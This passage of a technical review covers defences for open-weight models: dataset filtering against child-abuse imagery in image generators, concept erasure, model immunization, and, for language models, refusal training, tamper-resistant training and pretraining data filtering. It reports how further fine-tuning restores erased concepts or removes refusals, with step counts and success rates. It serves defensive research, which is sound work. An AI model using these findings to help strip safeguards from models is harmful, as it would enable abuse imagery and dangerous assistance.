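Filtering made raters clearly less confident that the models' pictures showed a child in glasses. But by the formula above, 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23%, even though filtering had removed nearly 94% of the pictures of children from the model's training data. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) puts the extra effort at up to about ten prompts. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such pictures harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

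This does not refute the idea of a threshold, because the filter left thousands of pictures of children in the smaller dataset and hundreds of thousands in the larger one, far more than the few dozen or few hundred that mattered in the face experiments. Kale and colleagues leave open whether removing, say, 99.9% of the relevant images would stop a model from learning a concept, and no current detector comes close to catching that share.

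Creţu and colleagues take the lower number of attempts on LAION-Face as a sign that filtering is less effective on bigger datasets. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but dataset size was not the only difference. The filter also missed about twice the share of children in LAION-Face, and every picture in that dataset contains a face.

The largest change was in age. Children generated by filtered models looked between 6.5 and 7.9 years older than those from unfiltered ones, after allowing for differences in image quality and style. One plausible reason is that detectors miss a sixteen-year-old more easily than a toddler, so the children left in the training data were older. The shift could matter because some American states punish offences involving younger children more heavily and offenders have preferences about age. But a fifteen-year-old is still a child, so a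 filter that mainly replaces younger children with teenagers has not prevented CSAM.

### Further training

Further training on pictures of children removed most of the filtered models' protection. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The children still looked 2.6 and 3.3 years older, respectively, so the filtering still had a small effect. The further training took a tiny fraction of the effort of training from scratch, so $t_1$ was far below the level that a secure open model would need.

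The researchers also taught the models the likeness of three child actors. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, either in how often raters saw a child in glasses or in how recognisable the child was. Five internal raters judged a small number of pictures, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, many offenders target a particular child, and the filter may not help at all against them. The researchers used photographs that the actors had made public, and later wrote that ideally they would have sought consent from the children and their parents.

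These results could be due to pictures of children that the filter missed, so Creţu and colleagues also tested a concept that could not have been in the training data. They chose Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon character that came out in November 2022, a few months after version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. No prompt they tried made that model produce the character. After further training, 87 out of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for "little cat", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85 out of 100.

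The researchers conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models". The Sprigatito test supports part of this. It shows that someone can later add a concept that was absent from the training data, as expected, since people fine-tune image models largely to add new characters and styles. But a cartoon cat is a poor guide to how much work it would take to add realistic children to a model trained without any images of them. The tested model had already been trained on cats and cartoons, and its training run was far larger than any the researchers could do for their own models. Also, only one researcher judged the results.

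Whether "no protection" is accurate also depends on the attacker. The filter would still limit someone who only downloads a model and types prompts, and the slump in explicit fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that many users do not bother to restore what a developer removed. That is not very reassuring here, because Creţu and colleagues expect offenders to be highly motivated and to help one another. Thorn predicted that separating the data would also hinder misuse through fine-tuning, which looks too optimistic if the developer removes only the pictures of children.

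Even with better detectors, an open model would need to resist further training, which Kale and colleagues also list as an open problem. Ideally, a model would accept new training on pictures of children or on adult sexual content but resist learning both together, and they say researchers have barely explored this. Methods for building such resistance often require training on the material the model should resist learning, which developers generally cannot lawfully hold.

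### Playgrounds, mothers and young women

A perfect filter would leave the model unable to draw children, as intended. That rules out picture books, school brochures and family scenes, a loss users would notice at once. Creţu and colleagues looked for less obvious effects by prompting the filtered and unfiltered models for three things that often appear alongside children: a playground, a mother and a woman.

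Filtering out pictures of children made playgrounds harder to generate for models trained on LAION-Face but not for those trained on CC3M. The researchers suspect that the filter removed most of the playgrounds from LAION-Face, because every picture in it contains a face and the faces at a playground mostly belong to children. More than half of CC3M's pictures have no people in them, which probably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

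Mothers did not become harder to generate, and in some cases they became easier, perhaps because the model no longer had to learn to draw a baby too. But the women looked older on both datasets, probably because the filtering removed pictures of some young women whom detectors mistook for girls, and pictures of young mothers, which often include their children. On LAION-Face, prompts for a mother or a woman also produced more images that looked like paintings. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

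Standard measures of image quality mostly did not reflect these changes. They average over many kinds of picture, and their scores changed significantly after filtering in only two cases.

Wrongly flagged pictures explain some of the damage, but not all of it. When the researchers switched to filters that made fewer such errors, mothers on LAION-Face no longer looked significantly older. On CC3M, however, the less strict filter led to fewer playgrounds and more mothers who looked painted, neither of which the stricter filter had caused. Larger datasets would probably leave enough pictures of playgrounds for a model to learn from, but they would not correct the bias in which mothers remain, because a filter that removes younger women more often will skew the ages of those left at any scale.

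### How far the results carry over

Glasses are a small, common accessory that a model can add to a face without changing anything else. Sexual content involves bodies and poses, so combining it with children may be harder than adding glasses. If it is, the study overstates how easily a filtered model could produce CSAM. Nearly all the test pictures showed faces, and any visible bodies were clothed, so the results are no evidence about images that hide the face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check how well glasses stand in for sexual content, since that would mean generating CSAM.

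The small size of the models probably biases the results in the other direction. With a similar detector, a developer training on billions of pictures would leave many more pictures of children in the data, and larger models are generally better at combining concepts. The researchers therefore treat their CC3M results as an upper limit on how difficult the task would be with a larger model. That is reasonable for pictures of children wearing glasses, but the results do not establish how difficult it would be to produce CSAM.

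They also tested the filter on its own. A tenfold increase in attempts might give a closed model's other safeguards more chances to catch someone, but only the user sees the failed attempts on an open model.

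## Erasing a concept from a finished image model

A developer that relies on filtering has to decide what to remove before training begins. If it discovers a problem afterwards, it has to train the model again. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took about 150,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. Concept erasure takes far less computation. The developer briefly trains a finished model to stop producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style.

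After most erasure methods, the concept returns when someone trains the model further, even on harmless pictures. Researchers have since tried to make the erasure withstand later training. Some of their methods work well against the kind of training they were built to resist, but much less well against other kinds.

### How erasure works

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method that later studies still use for comparison. At each step of generating a picture, the network can estimate the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's influence. Image software normally multiplies this difference by a number above one so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. ESD trains the model to shift its estimate in the opposite direction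 when the prompt names the unwanted concept.

The developer starts with two identical copies of the model. The weights of the first, $\theta^*$, stay fixed, and the weights of the second, $\theta$, change. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The second copy starts to draw the concept from its name, $c$, and stops partway, leaving a noisy picture $x_t$.
2. The first copy estimates the noise in $x_t$ with the prompt $c$, and again with no prompt.
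3. The developer's software combines the two estimates into a target that points away from the concept.
4. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the second copy's estimate for $c$ moves towards the target.

In symbols:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

The left side is the estimate that the second copy learns to give at step $t$ when the prompt is $c$. On the right, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)$ is the original model's estimate without a prompt, the term in square brackets is the influence of the concept's name, and $\eta$ sets how far to move the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the original model's estimate for one number in the picture is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.6 with the prompt $c$. The concept's influence is 0.1, so the target is 0.4 if $\eta$ is 1 and 0.2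 if $\eta$ is 3.

Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, using one picture at a time. They needed no collection of images because they supplied only the concept's name and the original model supplied the rest. Developers generally cannot lawfully hold CSAM, and erasing it directly would probably raise the same legal problem even without a collection, because the method has the model begin to draw the concept. Erasing adult nudity instead avoids this problem.

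The result depends on which weights the developer changes. Changing only the layers that process the prompt removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist, with little effect on other styles. Nudity can appear even when the user doesn't ask for it, so the researchers changed the other layers to remove it.

The researchers tested the erased model on 4,703 prompts, many of which did not mention nudity. An automated detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 and 134 from the erased model. Brief retraining therefore suppressed nudity better than the costly filter used for version 2.0, at least in the models as released.

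Pushing harder removed more nudity but did more damage to everything else:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy in pictures of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Some concepts were hard to erase. When the researchers tried to remove churches, the model mostly stopped drawing crosses but kept drawing churches. In tests on ten kinds of object, erasing one kind reduced the share of its pictures that a classifier recognised from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. It also reduced the share for the other nine kinds, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

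Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim was understandable as a comparison with filters that users can switch off, but they had not tested the effect of training the erased model further.

### Why erased concepts return

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran that test on seven erasure methods, including ESD. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen pictures of the same general type, none of which showed the erased concept. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained it on pictures of other celebrities. The fine-tuning was meant to imitate an ordinary update by a developer or user, not to undo the erasure.

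The table gives the share of test pictures from version 1.4 that showed the erased concept, before and after this extra training. "Unsafe content" here means self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
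| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 99.9% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

UCE held up best. It calculates new values for the layers that process the prompt, rather than training the model step by step, so that a celebrity's name comes to mean something like "a celebrity". This works well when a concept is tied to a name, but UCE hardly removed unsafe content, and 65% of the test pictures were still unsafe before any further training. Its durability therefore helps little if a developer is worried about nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it.

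Further training sometimes made a model generate an erased concept that the prompt hadn't mentioned. For example, after the researchers erased cars and kept aeroplanes, further training could lead the model to generate a car when asked for an aeroplane. A company that fine-tunes an erased model for an innocent purpose could see it generate more harmful content that nobody asked for, and Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer or the company would then be responsible.

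The likely explanation is that erasure often breaks the link between a word and a picture without removing the model's ability to draw the picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy the concept. ESD's objective looks like steering, since it trains the model to move away from a concept it still has to recognise.

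To see how harmless training could undo this, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified diffusion model with a single matrix of weights, $W$. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of directions that represent the erased concept, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of directions in which the new pictures push the weights. They proved that

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}(\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t)\rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

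Here $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t$ is the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights at noise step $t$. $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ picks out its part in the erased directions, and the double bars give that part's size. The factor $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture, and $\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})$ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions. Some of the new training must act on the erased concept if $\gamma$ is above zero, but if the two sets are at right angles, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula does not determine whether the concept returns.

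Some overlap is hard to avoid in practice, because any training on faces changes weights that the model uses for all faces, including the erased one. The proof covers only the simplified model, and the researchers leave open whether it extends to real models, but it is consistent with what they observed.

Later work confirmed the pattern for deliberate retraining. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (*GIFT*, 2025) used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style and then trained the model on imitations of his paintings. The style returned within 100 steps, and training the erased model to produce it was essentially no harder than training the original. Explicit content also returned quickly.

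### Preparing a model against later training

If fine-tuning undoes erasure, a developer can try to make the fine-tuning itself fail. Researchers call this model immunization. One of the first such methods for image generators was IMMA, which Amber Yijia Zheng and Raymond Yeh published in 2024. The developer copies the model, trains the copy for a few steps on unwanted pictures, as a future user might, and measures how well it has learned them. The developer then changes the original weights so that the next copy will learn less, and repeats the process many times. *Patronus* (2025) follows the same two-level scheme and adds training on harmless pictures so that the model stays useful. The general form is

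$$\max_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k) - \lambda L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the set of weights the developer will release and $\theta_k$ is what they become after $k$ simulated steps of unwanted training. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the error on unwanted pictures, which the developer wants to keep high even after that training. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the error on harmless pictures, which should stay low, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets.

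According to Abdalla and colleagues, IMMA blocked unwanted training but made the model much worse at learning and drawing harmless subjects. Their own method, GIFT, does not simulate an attack. It alternates between ordinary training on harmless pictures and training that minimises

$$L_{\text{immunize}} = L_{\max} + \beta L_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term, $L_{\max}$, is the negative of the model's error on unwanted pictures, so minimising it makes the model worse at them. The second, $L_{\text{noise}}$, trains the network's internal signals for those pictures to resemble random noise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The second term is there because a network can produce bad pictures of a concept without having lost it. Earlier layers may still hold information that the last ones have stopped using, and further training can make the network use it again.

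Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artistic styles and explicit content. For each, they used one set of pictures to protect the model and a separate set to attack it. They scored how closely the generated images matched the prompt and resembled the training pictures, and checked whether the protected model could still learn harmless subjects.

GIFT's best-known result concerns explicit content, and Kamachee and colleagues cite it as resistance to up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. The evidence is sample pictures taken after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, in which the protected model produced noise or failed images while still learning a harmless subject. GIFT gives no success rate for this result. Another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless prompt seemed to strengthen the protection, the opposite of what happened to most erased models, but the researchers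 had not yet worked out why.

GIFT protected artistic styles less completely. It blocked Van Gogh's style entirely until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the paintings it was being trained on, but it could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. This may be enough protection for an artist, but it might not be enough for abuse imagery, because a close copy of an abusive picture is itself abusive.

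Abdalla and colleagues say that GIFT does not guarantee full immunity. They protected against one concept at a time, and they warn that the method may damage harmless concepts that look similar to the blocked one. This is a serious problem for blocking CSAM, which shares features with ordinary pictures of children and with lawful pictures of adults. GIFT also needs examples of the content it is meant to block.

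### What a step costs

A training step is one update of the weights. If each step takes a second on one graphics card, 2,500 steps take about 42 minutes. Creţu and colleagues argued that adapting a secure open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, which for Stable Diffusion 2.0 meant 150,000 hours of computing. By that standard, 2,500 steps is almost nothing. The protection might have lasted longer, since the published test stopped there, but the test doesn't show long-term resistance.

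A step count only partly specifies how much training a model gets, because the person training it chooses how many pictures each step uses and other settings that affect how much the model learns from each step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which mainly concerns text models, therefore argues that developers should assume an attacker who chooses these settings and has a given training budget.

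Ordinary users can easily fine-tune a model for longer than many tests do. Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, point out that people who fine-tune models run thousands of updates and so overcome defences designed for short training. Their method, CLAMP, is meant to limit the progress of unwanted training over a long run.

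### Training that the developer did not expect

Real users can differ from the simulated one in other ways than training for longer. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of four methods under varied conditions. Three of them, IMMA, CLAMP and MIMA (a version of IMMA for several concepts at once), were used to keep Stable Diffusion 1.4 from learning the styles of particular artists. The fourth protects image classifiers.

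They compared each protected model with an unprotected one after both had received the same training. A score of 20 means the protected model's pictures resembled the artist's work 20% less than the unprotected model's did. Even unrelated pictures have something in common, so a score of 20 or 30 can mean the style is completely absent. A score of zero means no protection, and a negative score means the protected model learned the style better than the unprotected one.

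The averages below are calculated from the scores for individual artists or groups of artists. The last two columns give the variations with the smallest and largest average effect in the main tests.

| Method | Training as in the original tests | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 16.3 | 3.5 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 26.3 | 9.2 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 |

CLAMP lost little under the mildest variation, so its protection is real. But anyone who has the weights can try several kinds of training and keep whichever works, so the last column is the one that matters against a determined person. Every variation took far less effort than training a new model.

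Preparing the model for more kinds of training is the obvious remedy. *Patronus* mixes several simulated strategies, and *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) simulates a range of datasets, methods and settings. But when Li and colleagues broadened IMMA's preparation to cover one of their variations, its average score under that variation fell from 9.1 to 8.8. They tried only simple changes and left better defences to future work.

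This difficulty arises partly because the developer can simulate only a small fraction of the possible sequences of fine-tuning updates. The developer adjusts the weights until the simulated sequences no longer restore the concept, but training that starts or proceeds a little differently may still restore it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome.

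GIFT was not among the four methods. It may generalise better because it does not simulate a particular attack, and Abdalla and colleagues found that it resisted two common ways of fine-tuning. But two is a small sample, and IMMA's protection had also carried over between two methods before Li and colleagues found variations that weakened it. Their image tests used artists' styles, so it is uncertain how far the scores apply to sexual content.

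Immunization could still help prevent fine-tuning from removing a restriction by accident. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on landscapes has no reason to try to bypass its protection, and GIFT's protection survived 1,000 steps of harmless training. If that result holds more widely, many ordinary fine-tunes would keep the developer's restriction.

### Use in released models

Developers of open video models do not appear to have adopted these methods. Kamachee and colleagues searched the English-language technical reports for ten popular families of open video generators and found no mention of erasure or protection against tampering. They also wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied, with a brief message that mentioned data filtering and testing. Some developers may have done more than they reported, or reported it in another language.

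Most of the research has used image models, though a few teams have tried the same erasure algorithms on video models. Kamachee and colleagues consider the algorithms equally applicable to video, but they describe practical methods that resist relearning in video models as work in progress.

Among image developers, Stability AI comes closest to doing this, because it trains its models further to remove concepts before release. A user could still bring a concept back by fine-tuning the model, unless the company also makes the weights resist later training.

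## Refusal training and filtered text in open language models

Developers of open language models do not want their models to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. Like developers of image models, they have tried data filtering and safety fine-tuning, which teaches a finished model to refuse certain requests. A little further training usually undoes the refusals. Filtering has resisted further training better, but mainly for specialised scientific knowledge, and researchers now dispute how much of that resistance is real.

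### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its main training run, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. It picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, including facts its developer would rather it did not share. A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to refuse requests.

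The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a dangerous request $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ is a refusal, and the rejected answer $y^-$ is one that helps. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

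Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage of training, $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes refusing more likely relative to helping. The formula doesn't reward the model for losing the knowledge it would need to help. The model can reach a low loss by recognising a type of request and opening its reply with an apology.

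*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which fine-tuning rarely changes. Refusals can conceal those abilities. The released version of gpt-oss, an open-weight language model from OpenAI (August 2025), scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost 0% without hurting its general ability. A copy with extra training in biology then outscored human experts on the same questions, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more.

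Further training can disrupt a model's tendency to refuse without teaching it anything dangerous. Even training on harmless text can do this by accident, much as training on harmless pictures can bring back a concept that a developer has erased from an image model. Some safety fine-tuning methods aim to change more than this tendency, but O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone them within several hundred training steps.

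### Training against a simulated attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a longer-lasting safeguard. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), uses the same two-level scheme as IMMA, the early immunization method for image models. It simulates an attack on a copy of the model, measures the harm, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will regain less of what the safeguard suppressed. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and each simulated attack lasts 64 steps. The researchers repeated this loop 750 times to protect against dangerous knowledge and 100 times to protect refusals.

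In symbols, the developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $a(\theta)$ is the model's weights after further training by attack $a$. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy has regained the unwanted ability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model has lost ordinary ability. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. For biology and cybersecurity, the researchers gave the first term four times the weight of the second.

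The second term has two parts of its own:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

For a harmless text $x$, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next token. The other part penalises any difference between the network's activations, $h_\theta(x)$, and those it produced before the loop began, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$.

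An exact solution would require too much computation, because the developer would have to trace the influence of every starting weight through all 64 steps of each simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treated the attack's changes as a fixed amount added to the starting weights. They calculated which adjustment would make the attacked copy less capable and applied the same adjustment to the original model.

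They also had to decide what to measure after each simulated attack. The obvious choice is the attacker's own error, which the developer would try to push up. When they tried this, the error shot up for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly came down again, so a slightly more patient attacker would have succeeded. Measuring uncertainty worked better. The entropy of a prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

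where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th possible next token. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which means the model is guessing. By setting $L_{\text{TR}}$ to the negative of the entropy, the researchers trained the model so that an attacked copy would still be guessing. After enough rounds, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in the attack.

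The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but require the kind of expertise that a dangerous project would need. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers then trained the protected models further in 24 to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps.

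| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before further training | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after further training | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| RMU, an earlier method, average after further training | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

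RMU's protection almost disappeared, while most of TAR's survived. But TAR lowered the model's scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to choose its model over a competitor's.

TAR was much less effective for refusals than for knowledge. After further training, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer from the TAR model succeeded (61.7% in the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation quality also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Even for knowledge, TAR's protection was less reliable against some kinds of training that differed from the simulated attacks, a weakness the image methods share.

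### Comparing the defences

Tamirisa and colleagues chose the attacks used to test their own defence, as most developers of such defences do. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test in *TamperBench* because, they note, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while other teams find that the best methods resist several hundred.

Researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, some undefended and five with published defences. They ran each attack on each model 40 times with different settings. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each model and attack, they kept the highest score from the trials that lowered the model's result on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than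 10%.

That last condition matters because a model that readily complies with harmful requests can look dangerous on the harmfulness scale yet have too little knowledge to help anyone. When the researchers dropped the condition, one 8-billion-parameter model's general result fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the condition in place, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Two preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no safer. Under one attack, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families scored 0.81 and 0.83, respectively.

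The published defences all started from the same version of Llama 3 8B, so they can be compared fairly directly. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 of the roughly 27 points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which trains a model to process harmful and harmless requests differently, preserved the model's ability but lowered the worst score by only 0.01.

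CRL did reduce the accidental loss of safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, the undefended model averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale and the CRL version averaged 0.26. This reduction is useful for preserving safeguards in ordinary fine-tunes, but it falls well short of a restriction that holds in every fine-tune.

Hossain and colleagues also recreated seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average score under deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences destroyed almost all of the Llama models' general ability, yet the average score under deliberate attacks stayed at 0.70 or higher.

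The researchers also tested the defences against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% of the training data harmful. After they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, it cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Defences like this might protect a model when someone trains it on a carelessly assembled dataset. Under the full-strength attack, every model still reached at least 0.82 with the tuned defences.

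TamperBench measures refusals, and TAR's best results concerned knowledge, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR even for comparison. They said it was delicate and required a lot of compute, and cited two earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried data filtering instead. They trained several language models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without documents on biology that could contribute to a biological weapon.

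Their filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms from a list, and nearly 92% of the documents in the main dataset contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model trained to recognise the unwanted topics then judges the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted every document that failed the first, which removed 8.42% of the main dataset. Many of these documents were harmless, but the researchers preferred deleting too much to missing something.

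The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from the set Tamirisa and colleagues had used, but found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions that never showed the model all the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test.

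O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss in other areas. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. This compares well with TAR, and with the image filter that Creţu and colleagues tested, which removed many harmless pictures and changed how the model drew mothers and playgrounds. But standard tests can miss effects like those, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have changed their models in ways the tests did not detect.

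The filtered models also withstood much more further training than earlier safeguards had. After up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on the kind of biology text that had been removed, they still had not matched the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the removed topics, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles a finished model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. If this result carries over to other models, filtered models would remain ignorant of the removed topics after most ordinary fine-tuning.

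For a determined person, 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. The full run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used 300 million tokens, roughly 0.06% of the models' original training text. That is far less effort than training a new model, which is the standard that Creţu and colleagues set. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power. Experts spent more than $200,000 on the fairly harmless question set and documents used in these experiments, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

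Their argument about scarce data is much weaker for images. A person who wanted to restore what Creţu and colleagues filtered out would need ordinary pictures of children, which are easy to find.

### Supplying the missing information

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, each designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the models trained on filtered text did well.

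This matters because many language models now search the web and read what they find. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that draws on dozens of papers. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text even when it was in the prompt, so combining it with filtering covered more kinds of misuse than either did alone. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

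Image models may have a similar weakness. Many accept a picture along with a text prompt, so a user could supply a picture of a child to a model that never learned to draw children.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about the removed topics, hoping this would interfere with later learning. It made no convincing difference, and training on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text made the models better at guessing.

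Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined two of the published models and found that the measured advantage of filtering can disappear or reverse, so slow recovery in one set of tests does not guarantee slow recovery in others. The filtered models still lack the knowledge when released, which limits what people can get from them by prompting alone.

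### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well for behaviour than for facts. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from their training data, then taught their models to refuse harmful requests. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on the unfiltered text, possibly because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

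O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Knowledge of how to carry out a particular laboratory procedure is different because it comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes a similar distinction, but adds that filtering failed for some narrower scientific topics. It suggests that removing a whole field of science or engineering may give more durable results than removing a small part of one.

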